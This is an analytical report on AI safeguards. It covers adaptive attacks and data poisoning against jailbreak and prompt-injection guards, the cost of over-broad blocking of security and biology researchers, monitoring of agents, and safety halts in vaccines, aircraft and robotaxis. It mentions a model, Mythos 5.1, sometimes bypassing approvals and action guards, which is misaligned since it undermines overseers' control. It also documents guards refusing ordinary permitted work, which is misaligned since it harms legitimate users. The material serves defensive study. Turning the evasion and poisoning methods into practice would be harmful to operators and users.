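Researchers chose the altered jailbreaks in Peng and colleagues' tests in advance, but real attackers can study a defence and look for its gaps. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) showed that such adaptive attacks can beat published defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injections.

Liang and colleagues let an attacker read their four new rules and reword each of 113 blocked injections up to five times. The attacker got 38 of them through. Another 50 could not have got through with any rewording, because they needed a fixed piece of text that the rules already matched. Prompt injections can therefore contain fixed fragments, much as computer worms do, and a rule based on such a fragment is hard to evade.

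The system then learned from the 38 successful rewordings and caught them all after one update. This shows that it could learn to catch attacks it had already seen, but not that it would stop the next set. The update also raised the share of harmless texts that it flagged from 0.4% to 2%. If a fleet handled ten million tasks a day, each with one harmless text, false alarms would rise from 40,000 to 200,000 a day. A few more updates like this could make the defence unusable.

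Developers can also train the defence against an attacker that keeps improving. *DARWIN* (2026) did this and reports that its guard caught an average of 95% of unsafe content across nine tests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) gives more direct evidence from human attackers, who spent over 1,700 hours on its system without finding a universal jailbreak. A jailbreak counted as universal only if it extracted detailed answers to every dangerous question in the test.

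An attacker who wants an agent to leak one file needs to succeed only once. Peng and colleagues similarly consider rapid response more suitable when each failure does little damage or when an attacker needs help over a long period. Anthropic relied on the second condition in 2025. It assumed that building a weapon would take weeks or months of guidance, and expected highly effective public jailbreaks to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. That would be far too often for an agent that could do irreversible harm in a single action.

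### Examples that an attacker has corrupted

A defence that learns from attacks gives attackers some influence over what it learns. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by corrupting the examples used for rapid response. With 1% of the training data corrupted, the retrained guard wrongly blocked up to 100% of a chosen kind of harmless request, such as questions in a particular format, while a guard trained on clean examples blocked almost none. In other tests, corruption on the same scale made the guard miss up to 96% of harmful requests.

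Newsome and colleagues had found a similar weakness in worm signatures 20 years earlier. Imitation, the step that lets a guard learn from one attack, can make this weakness worse. It multiplies corrupted examples along with genuine ones, so one attacker can have a large effect on the guard.

Huang and colleagues tried two remedies. A model that screened incoming examples missed 10% of the corrupted ones and wrongly rejected 4% of the clean ones. Using an imitator that was harder to manipulate worked better, cutting false blocks on law questions from 98% to zero. The researchers warn that a more adaptive attacker might still defeat this remedy, citing success rates above 90% for such attackers against other defences reported to be nearly unbreakable.

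They conclude that a rapid-response system can't adapt quickly, generalise well and resist tampering all at once. Their second remedy suggests that the conflict is less absolute, at least against the attacks they tried. The conflict still means that an operator should check reported attacks against its logs before training a guard on them, and limit how many examples can come from one source. Testing the new guard on harmless requests may reveal false blocks. Missed attacks are harder to find, because the guard may fail only on attacks that somebody has prepared.

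### When nobody is attacking

None of these experiments covers accidents, which are more common in real use. An accident has no technique to imitate, so the operator has to define the class by its root cause. In the case of Shumer's deleted files, a language model could easily write 1,000 variants in which an agent deletes a home directory during a cleanup, and a guard could learn to stop them all. But if the cause was a misread variable, the same mistake might next lead an agent to overwrite or upload the folder, and the guard would not have been trained on either.

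A guard that blocks a type of damage can still be useful because it may also stop accidents whose causes nobody has found. A check on the target of each deletion could have prevented both Shumer's loss and the erased Windows drive, although their causes were different. The operator can use such a check while looking for the cause, and then fix the cause.

Some attacks succeed for reasons outside the model. If a guard stops running for an hour, attacks it would normally block may succeed, and training it on them won't help. Anthropic's 2025 report lists infrastructure improvements, not retraining, as the possible remedy for jailbreaks caused by infrastructure failures.

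Users' wishes can also make the boundary of a class unclear. Weng, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentAntibody* that people often say what result they want without saying which ways of getting it are acceptable. Their system, designed to resist prompt injection, learns each user's limits from concrete cases. But a request to "free up some disk space" is just as unclear when no attacker is involved. One user's complaint that an agent deleted old photographs may justify a rule for that user only, because a fleet-wide rule should cover actions that almost nobody wants.

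### How to test the boundary of a class

Before applying a rule to a whole fleet, an operator can test whether the rule is based on the right attack class. The test needs a stated cause, variants of the failure that the rule's author has not seen, and harmless tasks that closely resemble the failure.

1. State the cause in a sentence, such as "the agent changes the variable that stores the home directory and then deletes the folder it points to". Remove that cause from the recorded failure and replay it. If the agent fails as often as before, the stated cause is wrong or incomplete.

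2. Create variants that keep the cause and change everything else, including the wording, the file names and the operating system. Replay them to confirm that the agent really fails, and set some aside before anyone writes the rule or trains the guard. For an attack, some of these should come from a person or model that is trying to get past the rule.

3. Collect harmless tasks that share as much as possible with the failure except its cause. For the deletion example, these could include removing a temporary folder inside the home directory, or deleting the home directory of an old account at the user's request.

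If a defence rule stops all 300 unseen variants in a test, the statistical "rule of three" gives 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1% of variants like those. The conclusion is weaker if one model wrote all 300, because they may all omit the same kinds of attack.

Harmless tasks that resemble the failure are much rarer in real use than in the test, so estimating how many a rule would wrongly block each day requires knowing how often they occur. Suppose they make up one in 1,000 of a fleet's ten million daily tasks, and the rule blocks 15% of them. It would wrongly stop 1,500 tasks a day. A random sample of ordinary tasks could easily miss this, because even a sample of 10,000 would include only about ten that resemble the failure, and the rule would probably block one or two of those.

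The combination of results also suggests what to change:

| Unseen variants | Similar harmless tasks | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | Allowed | None that this test can detect |
| Missed | Allowed | The rule is too narrow, perhaps because it depends on particular wording |
| Stopped | Blocked | The rule is too broad, or needs context such as what the user asked for |
| Missed | Blocked | The rule depends on something unrelated to the cause |

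A written description of what the rule should allow makes harmless tasks easier to collect. Anthropic's description of its cybersecurity guards lists debugging, log analysis and the study of malicious programs among the uses that they should not block. Such a description can also help to correct a guard that blocks too much. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a guard that blocked nearly all biology questions. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company later rewrote the guard's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, and retrained the guard on examples based on them. In Anthropic's tests, this cut the number of biology requests diverted to a less capable model by about 85%, while the guard still generally caught harmful ones.

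## What does a block that is too broad cost?

Suppose a fleet handles 100 million requests a day and one in a million is harmful. A rule blocks 95% of the harmful requests and 0.1% of the legitimate ones. Each day it blocks 95 harmful requests and about 100,000 legitimate ones, or roughly 1,050 legitimate requests for every harmful one.

The cause is the base rate, the share of all requests that are harmful. If that share is *h*, and the rule catches a fraction *c* of harmful requests and wrongly stops a fraction *f* of the others, it blocks about *f*/(*c* × *h*) legitimate requests for each harmful one. Raising *c* from 95% to 100% would stop five more harmful requests a day, while halving *f* would spare 50,000 legitimate ones. *f* would have to fall to about one in a million for the rule to block as many harmful requests as legitimate ones.

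An operator can also raise the base rate by applying the rule to less traffic. If all 100 harmful requests involve one tool that 1% of requests use, a rule limited to that tool wrongly blocks 1,000 requests a day instead of 100,000 and catches the same number of harmful requests.

If each wrongly stopped user loses five minutes, worth $5, then 100,000 mistakes a day cost $500,000. Under the *C*/*L* rule, the block is worthwhile only if the average harmful request it stops would have caused more than about $5,300 of damage. Deleting a folder would usually cause less damage than that, but help with a biological weapon would cause far more.

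Lost minutes are only part of the cost. An operator would want to measure at least these:

| Cost | A way to measure it |
|---|---|
| Lost work | Tasks completed with the rule and without it |
| Legitimate research refused | Share of tasks stopped in each profession, rather than the average for all users |
| Users who leave | Later usage by people the rule stopped, compared with similar people it didn't |
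| Alerts that reviewers stop reading | Share of planted test alerts that reviewers catch |
| Computing | Extra computation as a share of what the agents themselves use |

### Lost work

Anthropic sells one model with two levels of safeguards, and comparing the two versions gives a rough measure of the work lost to stricter guards. Claude Fable 5.1 is open to everyone and has strict guards for cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser guards and is for vetted customers. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Mythos scored 60.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, and Fable scored 55.8%. The stricter guards may therefore have made Fable fail about one in twelve of the tasks it would otherwise have completed, although chance could explain some of a gap that small. The gap might have been wider if Anthropic hadn't passed the blocked cybersecurity tasks to an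 older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

Other test scores combine blocked tasks with failed ones. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether an agent can operate a computer, Fable got zero for every task in which its guards intervened. Anthropic doesn't say how many tasks this affected. An operator choosing between two agents needs to know whether the lower-scoring one can't do the work or isn't allowed to, so a benchmark should count completed, failed and blocked tasks separately.

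Per-request rates also understate how much false alarms disrupt agents, because a single task can take many requests. A guard that wrongly flags 0.05% of requests would interrupt 9.5% of tasks that take 200 requests, if its flags were independent. Real flags tend to cluster, so most tasks will never trigger the guard, while a security engineer's tasks may trigger it repeatedly.

### The people whom the 2026 safeguards stopped

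When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards sent requests on some topics to Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic said that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests but triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That average could be consistent with a total block for some professions. If 4% of sessions concerned security or biology, the safeguards could trigger in every one of them and the average could still be below 5%.

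The complaints came largely from those professions. In *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable*, Franceschi-Bicchierai (2026) reports that Valentina Palmiotti, a security researcher at IBM, said Fable rejected anything even loosely related to cybersecurity, including "innocuous tasks like reading a blog post". Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told the trade publication CSO that Fable's guards had rerouted his routine work on incident response and forensics. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* describes a bug report about a refusal to help edit a security architect's résumé, and quotes an immunologist who said the guards flagged the word "cancer". These anecdotes show that the errors affected work nobody had meant to block, but not how often the guards were wrong.

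Anthropic replied that the breadth was deliberate. It explained in August that building a more precise biology guard first would have delayed the model for everybody by weeks or months. That is a reasonable defence of a launch, because a biologist whose question went to an older model was no worse off than before Fable existed, and everyone else gained. The defence doesn't apply to an operator that adds a broad block after a failure, because that block takes away something people already rely on.

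Anthropic did apologise for hiding the safeguards that limited help with developing rival AI models, which meant users couldn't tell when one had intervened. In a statement that Willison reproduced, it said that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it for weaknesses, whereas a hidden one can be narrower and cause very few false positives. It called hiding the safeguards the wrong trade-off and made them visible. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while the company refined them. A low false-positive rate for a hidden block is hard to trust, since users can't report a block they don't know about.

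By September Anthropic had reduced the interruptions. Besides the 85% cut in biology described earlier, it said that Claude Code users could expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session with Fable 5.1 than with Fable 5. Part of this drop came from Anthropic's decision to let Fable look for software vulnerabilities, so that part doesn't show that the guard had become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Anthropic said Fable 5.1's guards were still more likely to trigger than those of Claude Opus 5, and professional work in virology, toxicology and drug design was still sent to Opus models.

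Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests among different AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). His remark doesn't show how many customers left.

A block also prevents less harm when attackers can easily switch to another model. Anthropic examined the bypass that Amazon had reported in June and found that many weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. It also found that every model it tested could produce the one demonstration of an exploit. An attacker whom Fable refused could therefore have used another model, so blocking the technique prevented little harm, but it still stopped some legitimate requests from users doing routine coding. This argument applies only to deliberate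 misuse, because an agent that is about to delete the wrong folder by accident won't switch to another model when it is blocked.

### Alerts that nobody can read

An operator could send the 100,095 flagged requests to human reviewers instead of blocking them. At two minutes each, the reviews would take about 3,300 hours a day, or more than 400 people working eight-hour shifts. Each reviewer would see one harmful request every four or five days and could dismiss every alert unread and still be right 99.9% of the time, so even conscientious people would probably start to skim.

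A second, more careful automatic check can remove most of the false alarms before people review them. If it clears 99% of the legitimate requests and still flags 95% of the harmful ones, about 1,000 mistaken alerts and 90 correct ones remain, which five people could read in a day, but four or five harmful requests slip through. This calculation assumes that the two checks make different mistakes, which is less likely if they share a base model.

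### What Anthropic's guards refuse and cost

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, guards trained on examples generated from a written list of what is and isn't allowed, now work in two stages like this. The version it described in early 2025 checked questions and answers separately. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and needed 23.7% more computing, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. *Constitutional Classifiers++* compares that design with three later ones:

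| Guard | Share of real requests refused | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Checks questions and answers separately | 0.073% | 100 |
| Reads each answer together with its question | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small guard checks everything, larger guard rechecks what it flags | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe checks everything, then probe and larger guard judge together | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The probe in the last design is a simple classifier that uses the internal activity of the model it protects. The model computes this activity anyway, so the probe adds almost no computing. It sent about 5.5% of traffic to the larger guard, and the two together refused 0.05%. At 100 million requests a day, the probe would block 5.5 million if it acted alone, while the pair would block 50,000. Anthropic estimates that the whole system would add about 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4.

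Anthropic describes the drop from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% improvement, but the figures aren't comparable. The 0.38% in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) comes from about 19 additional refusals in 5,000 conversations, each of which can contain many requests. The 0.05% is a share of single requests over a month. The final system refused about a third less than the 2025 design in the table. But it refused slightly more than the two designs before it, so its main advantage in these figures is that it needs little computing.

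The cheaper system seems to be at least as hard to beat. Hired attackers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the 2025 design. But with only one finding, the new system's true rate could plausibly be as high as one in 35,000, which is worse than the older design's observed rate of one in 53,000. The result is encouraging but doesn't prove that the new system is stronger.

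### The price of watching agents

Monitoring an agent's actions can take far more computing than screening questions about weapons. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the wider monitoring OpenAI introduced after the Hugging Face attack uses roughly 20% as much computing as the monitored models themselves, though this varies a lot between workloads. OpenAI's system also starts with classifiers that read a model's internal activity and need little computing. But it then sends suspicious cases to AI investigators, which examine the tool actions, the available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. Following a long task from start to finish takes much more computing than checking one answer.

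eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the 20% monitoring overhead applies to development, and that OpenAI said it wouldn't pass the cost directly to customers. eWeek likens the overhead to giving up a fifth of a computing cluster. But if monitoring adds 20% to the work it covers, it takes up a sixth of the total, or less if some work is unmonitored.

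The 20% leaves out the disruption from false alarms. When the monitor detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages OpenAI's safety, security and research staff. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This is a sensible default when a real breach could spread quickly, but a false alarm that takes an hour to investigate will interrupt a training run. An operator with a similar rule should record how many pauses were unnecessary and how long each lasted.

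### Narrower remedies

Asking users to confirm an action takes much less of their time than blocking it. If each of the 100,000 legitimate users in the opening example spends ten seconds on a question, they lose a total of about 280 hours a day, compared with 8,300 hours if a block delays each of them by five minutes. The question helps only if the person answering wants to prevent the harm. It suits accidental deletions and prompt injections, where the user is the victim, but an attacker asking for malicious code will click "yes".

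Limiting one tool works when the harm depends on that tool. For example, an operator can let an agent keep reading and writing files but send anything it deletes to a recycling folder for a month. The user can still finish the task, and the operator can reverse a mistake. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused research-cluster runs in which its frontier models could execute code or reach the internet through tools. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed each workload separately to decide whether it could resume. Separate reviews take more staff time than blocking or allowing everything at once, but harmless work doesn't have to wait for the riskiest work to become safe.

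Another option is to pass a flagged request to a less capable model, as Anthropic does with Fable. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the guards check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so an agent can trigger a switch through material that its user never typed. The conversation then stays with the weaker model unless the user switches back. Developers who build on Anthropic's programming interface have to set up the switch themselves, and until they do, a blocked request gets no answer. Switching is also a poor remedy for accidents, since a weaker model may be just as likely to delete the wrong folder.

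A developer can verify the identity of professionals and loosen the guards for them. Suppose 60,000 of the 100,000 daily mistakes fall on 20,000 security staff and biologists. Verifying those people would remove 60% of the mistakes without changing the rule for anyone else. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research can apply for Mythos through two recently expanded programmes. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a less restricted service for selected life science institutions and acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers".

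Verification takes time and leaves people out. Fable 5 was released in June, but in August Anthropic had only just enrolled the first participants in its life sciences programme. Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to organisations in the United States, and OpenAI's programme requires a service agreement, so students and independent researchers may not qualify for either. Operators still have to monitor verified users, because an attacker who stole a verified account would also get its looser restrictions. Verification works against misuse but not accidents, since a biologist's credentials don't make an agent less likely to misread a folder name.

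### Trying a rule silently

An operator can estimate most of these costs with a silent trial, which runs the rule on past or current traffic without blocking anything. Anthropic tested its latest Constitutional Classifiers this way for a month, on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic from December 2025. The 0.05% figure comes from that trial.

For the rule in the opening example, a trial could go like this:

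1. Run the rule on a random 1% of one day's traffic, or a million requests. It should match about 1,000 of them, which is enough to estimate the daily number of matches to within about 6%.

2. Have people read a random 300 of the matches. If all 300 are legitimate, the rule of three puts the share of correct matches below 1%.

3. Sort the matches by type of user and task, and count each interrupted task once, however many times it matched. An average of 0.1% may turn out to be zero for most users and 20% for microbiologists.

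4. Multiply the number of interrupted tasks by the cost of each interruption, and compare the total with the harm that the rule should prevent. Then repeat the trial with a narrower version.

Public test sets are a poor substitute for the operator's own traffic when estimating how much a guard will inconvenience users. Anthropic adjusted the first two designs in the table above to refuse 0.1% of the prompts in WildChat, yet one refused nearly twice as much real traffic as the other. *Constitutional Classifiers++* also reports that an early version of the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate guards did, although their refusal rates on WildChat were the same.

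The operator can learn little from a silent trial about what share of harmful requests the rule catches, because the sample of a million requests would contain about one harmful request. The operator has to measure that share with replays and deliberate attacks instead.

Past traffic also leaves out some of the people a rule affects. If biologists gave up on Fable in June, a trial of a narrower guard in August wouldn't include them and would underestimate how much they would gain from it. Some business customers require their AI provider to keep none of their data. The operator can still count matches in their traffic as they happen, but nobody can read the matches afterwards to check for mistakes.

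A silent trial also cannot show how people and agents would react to a block. A user might reword the request in ten seconds or abandon a day's work. An agent might look for another way to do the same thing. Anthropic reports that in its own tests, Mythos 5.1 could still sometimes bypass approvals and the automatic guards on its actions. To measure those reactions, the operator has to switch the rule on for a small share of the fleet, as in a staged release, and compare how many tasks the agents finish with and without it.

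## How many events have halted vaccines, aircraft and driverless cars?

An operator has time for a silent trial when the failure is mild. After deaths or serious injuries, regulators and manufacturers have had to decide quickly whether to halt use of a whole product. In the cases below, they halted it after between one and 15 events.

| Case | Events before the halt | Exposure | Expected by chance | Time to act |
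|---|---|---|---|---|
| RotaShield vaccine, 1999 | 15 reports | 1.5 million doses | About 15 in the week after a dose | About eight months from the first case |
| Johnson & Johnson vaccine, 2021 | 6 reports | 6.8 million doses | Probably under 3 | Six weeks from the first doses |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2019 | 2 crashes | About a million flights | 0.1 | 19 weeks from the first crash, three days from the second |
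| Cruise cars, 2023 | 1 crash | Not stated | Not needed | 24 days |
| Waymo cars on flooded roads, 2026 | 1 | Not stated | Not needed | Same day |
| Waymo cars on freeways, November 2026 | 12 | Not stated | Not needed | About six weeks |

The last three don't require an estimate of how likely they were to happen by chance, because the cars' records show what the software did. RotaShield had the most reports, but the statistical case against it at first looks the weakest.

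### RotaShield: fewer cases than chance would produce

RotaShield went on sale in the United States in 1998 to protect infants against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. By 7 July 1999, doctors and others had reported 15 vaccinated infants with intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into another and blocks it. Eight needed surgery, and all 15 recovered.

To check whether this was more than coincidence, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) compared the reports with the number expected from the background rate, as Bégaud and colleagues did, in an observed-versus-expected analysis. According to CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*, New York had 51 cases per 100,000 infants a year before the vaccine. One week at risk after each of 1.5 million doses adds up to about 28,800 infant-years, so about 15 infants would be expected to fall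 ill within a week of a dose by coincidence. The reports contained only 11.

CDC nevertheless recommended postponing the vaccine until November. It knew that the reports were incomplete, and two other studies suggested a raised risk. Those studies searched hospital records, so they missed far fewer cases. In the week after a dose, the rate was 314 per 100,000 infant-years at a Californian health organisation and 292 in Minnesota, about six times the New York rate.

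Those rates are based on only four infants, one in California and three in Minnesota. At New York's rate, the two studies together should have found about 0.7 cases in that week, and the chance of finding four or more would have been about one in 190. Four cases from a thorough search were therefore better evidence than 11 from voluntary reports.

The timing of the reports was also suspicious. Twelve infants fell ill in the first week after a dose and only one in the second. If the vaccine had no effect, each case would be about equally likely to fall in either week, and the chance of at least 12 of the 13 falling in the first would be about one in 590. This comparison needs no background rate, but it could be skewed because doctors may be more likely to report an illness that closely follows a vaccination. An operator can likewise compare failures in the days just after an update with those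 in the weeks that follow.

Delaying vaccination also had little downside at first, because the rotavirus season was four to six months away in most of the country and CDC expected more data within several months. *Intussusception among infants given an oral rotavirus vaccine* describes the 19-state investigation that had begun in May after nine reports. *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception* records that in October CDC's advisers voted to stop recommending the vaccine and its maker withdrew it. CDC later estimated the added risk at one or two cases per 10,000 infants.

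The permanent withdrawal is harder to defend than the postponement. Rotavirus put about 50,000 young American children in hospital each year, or about 125 for every 10,000 of the roughly four million children born annually. A vaccine that prevented even a tenth of those hospital stays would have prevented several times as many as it caused. However, an infant with a blocked bowel may need surgery, rotavirus killed only about 20 American children a year, and parents may reasonably object more to harm from a vaccine than from a virus.

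The CDC estimated that rotavirus killed 600,000 people a year worldwide. A risk that seemed too high for American infants could have been well worth taking in countries where the disease often killed, but those countries depended on the same manufacturer. Even the United States had no replacement vaccine until 2006.

### Johnson & Johnson: the same six cases against three backgrounds

On 13 April 2021, the CDC and FDA recommended pausing the use of Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine. *Joint CDC and FDA Statement on Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 Vaccine* (Schuchat and Marks, 2021) reported six cases of cerebral venous sinus thrombosis, a clot in the veins that drain the brain, after more than 6.8 million doses. All six patients were women aged 18 to 48 with low levels of platelets, the blood cells that help clots form. Their symptoms began six to 13 days after the injection.

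Counting 14 days at risk after each dose gives about 261,000 person-years. Estimates of how often these clots occur without a vaccine vary several-fold, so the table uses illustrative round figures.

| Assumed background | Expected cases | Chance of six or more |
|---|---|---|
| 10 clots per million people a year | 2.6 | 5% |
| 2 clots per million people a year | 0.5 | 1 in 56,000 |
| 10 per million, a tenth of them with low platelets | 0.26 | 1 in 3 million |

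Coincidence is barely believable under the first assumption and not believable under the third, even though the cases are the same. Defining the event narrowly makes a small count much stronger evidence, as long as nobody chose the definition to fit the cases. In this case, European regulators had already linked the same combination of clots and low platelets to AstraZeneca's vaccine, which works in a similar way. That link also made a causal mechanism more plausible.

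The expected numbers are if anything too high, since people injected in the previous fortnight had not yet completed their 14 days.

Six cases in 6.8 million doses is one in 1.1 million, with a 95% interval from one in 3.1 million to one in 520,000. The usual treatment for clots, heparin, could be dangerous for these patients, so doctors needed to know at once, though a harm this rare might otherwise have justified only a warning. The Hospitalist reports that Janet Woodcock, the acting head of the FDA, also stressed the need to alert the public. Two other vaccines were available, so a pause did less harm than it would have a few months earlier.

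The pause lasted ten days and ended with a warning about the clots. In May 2022 the FDA restricted the vaccine mainly to adults who could not or would not take a different one.

Critics argued that the pause did more harm than the clots by frightening people away from vaccination. Daily vaccinations in the United States peaked in mid-April 2021 and then fell. Defenders replied that demand was about to fall anyway, because the most eager people had already had their doses, and that concealing the problem would have damaged trust more. The national totals can't show whether the pause caused the decline, because it would have come at about the same time either way. Better evidence would come from comparing places or groups that had relied on this vaccine to different degrees, or from surveying the same people before and after the pause.

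A regulator can't assume that a brief pause is harmless, even if it deters few people from getting vaccinated. Suppose that a pause delays a million doses, which at the observed rate prevents about one clot. If one in 10,000 people who stay unvaccinated later dies of COVID-19, then deterring 10,000 people for good, or 1% of those whose doses were delayed, would lead to about one death. Both the million and the one in 10,000 are invented for illustration.

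### The 737 MAX: a calculation that permitted more flights

The Boeing 737 MAX had a program called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was pitched too steeply. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered it on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded on 7 November with a directive to pilots, according to FlightGlobal. The FAA then estimated how many crashes to expect if Boeing never changed the program.

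In outline, a fleet-risk calculation of this kind multiplies the number of aircraft, their years in service, the rate of the fault and the chance that the crew fails to recover. The last two factors correspond to *q* and *p* for an agent. The FAA assumed that only one crew in 100 would fail to recover. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, gives the resulting estimate as more than 15 fatal crashes and 2,900 deaths over 30 years for a fleet of 4,800 aircraft.

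The case for grounding was weaker than it sounds because the FAA expected a software fix by July 2019. Fifteen crashes in 144,000 aircraft-years is one per 9,600. If about 375 aircraft flew for the eight months until the fix, the chance of another crash was about one in 40.

Suppose, with invented costs, that an idle aircraft loses $10 million a year and that society values preventing a death at $10 million. Grounding the fleet until July would have cost $2.5 billion and prevented five deaths on average, a benefit of $50 million. Under the *C*/*L* rule, the aircraft should have kept flying unless about half of all crews, rather than one in 100, would fail.

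The decision therefore depended on that one assumption, and there were reasons to doubt it. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to the fault in a simulator, a delay that could have destroyed a real aircraft. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about this. The assumption also implied that for every crash, about 99 other crews should have met the fault and recovered. Searching airlines' records for those recoveries would have tested the assumption.

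The first crash itself suggested that the FAA's estimate of the risk was too low. If deliveries grew steadily, the MAX had flown for only about 170 aircraft-years by then, and the FAA's figures implied a less than 2% chance of a crash in that time. Regulators look hardest at aircraft that have crashed, so some of the crashes they study will have been unlikely, but this one was too unlikely for that to explain it.

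Officials gave other reasons for letting the flights continue. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the committee's staff that "pilots are part of the system". In February 2019 the FAA described the crash to the committee's chairman as a "one-off". The agency also had a strong safety record. FAA (2019) testimony to Congress reported one airline passenger death in the United States in ten years, over more than 90 million flights.

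On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed and killed 157 people. China, Britain, France, Germany and many other countries grounded the aircraft within two days, while the FAA said it had no basis to do so. ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing's 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights* gives unofficial estimates of about two fatal accidents per million flights for the MAX and one per ten million for the model before it. At the older model's rate, a million flights would produce an average of 0.1 fatal accidents, with about a 1 in 210 chance of two or more.

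The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March, after Boeing presented evidence linking the two crashes. The flight paths matched, and a part from the wreckage showed that the wing flaps were up, the position in which MCAS operates. The FAA had good reason to look for a shared cause. If the crashes had been unrelated, the crash rate would have been the same, but fixing MCAS would have prevented only one of them. However, the FAA had known since late 2018 that the first crash involved MCAS, so it could have acted on weaker evidence from the second.

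The "temporary" grounding lasted more than 18 months, until November 2020. With 387 aircraft idle, the first 18 months amounted to about 580 aircraft-years of lost flying. During the grounding, Boeing and the FAA also dealt with other problems, including wires so close together that a short circuit could, in a remote case, have made the pilot lose control.

### Cruise: one crash and a long absence

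On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed in front of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but struck the person and stopped. Its software then misclassified the impact as a side collision and tried to pull over, dragging the person forward.

According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the company spent three weeks searching old driving data and running simulations to see how often this could happen again. It estimated one collision with a risk of serious injury every 10 million to 100 million miles. If each of its 950 vehicles drove 100 miles a day, a figure assumed here for illustration, the fleet would have one such collision every three and a half months to three years.

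On 26 October Cruise paused its driverless fleet, citing the estimate, a recent decision by California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and a wish to improve trust. By 2 November it had a software update that would have kept the car still. The cars could have returned within weeks if the software fault had been the only concern, but the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, was already investigating how Cruise cars behaved around pedestrians, after two reports of crashes and two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

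Earlier that year Cruise had handled another fault very differently. Its software could misjudge the movement of articulated vehicles, such as buses with a joint in the middle, and this had caused one collision. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* reports that the company updated every affected car by 25 March and that the fault caused no other collisions. The October case also involved one crash, but that crash left a person under the car.

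According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024), the company resumed supervised operations on 14 May 2024, more than six months after the pause. Its owner, General Motors, gave up on robotaxis that December.

### Waymo: small restrictions, repeated failures

For a driverless car, a "recall" is often a record of a software update that the company has already made. In December 2023, two Waymo cars hit the same badly towed pickup truck in Phoenix within minutes of each other. Waymo updated its software, then filed a recall in February 2024. The two collisions weren't independent, but they showed that the mistake was repeatable.

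Waymo's 2025 school-bus recall shows how hard it can be to tell whether a fix has worked. After a software release that August, some cars stopped for a school bus and then drove on while its lights were still flashing. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) dates the first known event to 22 September. On 30 October the company decided to issue an urgent update, which reached all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November. The cars had received 12 citations but hit nobody.

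NHTSA had opened its own investigation after a single media report, according to its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 incidents. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that five of them were in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software, and that the district asked the company to stop driving near schools at pick-up and drop-off times. The NTSB, the federal accident investigator, is examining further incidents from January 2026.

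In November 2026 NHTSA began to review whether the recall had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* says that most of the reported incidents came after the fix. The fix may still have reduced the rate of incidents, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months and almost a year has passed since then. If there were 20 incidents before the fix and 25 after it, for example, the monthly rate would have fallen by nearly 80%. But the later incidents show that the update didn't fully remove the original cause, or that there was another one.

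Waymo acted much faster when it could restrict its cars without taking them off the road. On 20 April 2026, an empty car drove slowly into deep floodwater on a 40 mph road. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company changed its maps and weather controls the same day so that all 3,791 vehicles would avoid places and times with a high risk of flooding. One event was enough because the change was easy to make and to reverse.

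Problems on freeways have been harder to fix. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six cases of cars entering closed construction zones in Phoenix in April, five of them on one day, and seven near San Francisco on 18 May. Waymo restricted freeway driving after each group, updated the software in June and began returning to freeways on the 25th. If each day's events count as one cluster, the correction used earlier for Anthropic's test runs reduces the 13 events to the equivalent of about 2.3 independent ones.

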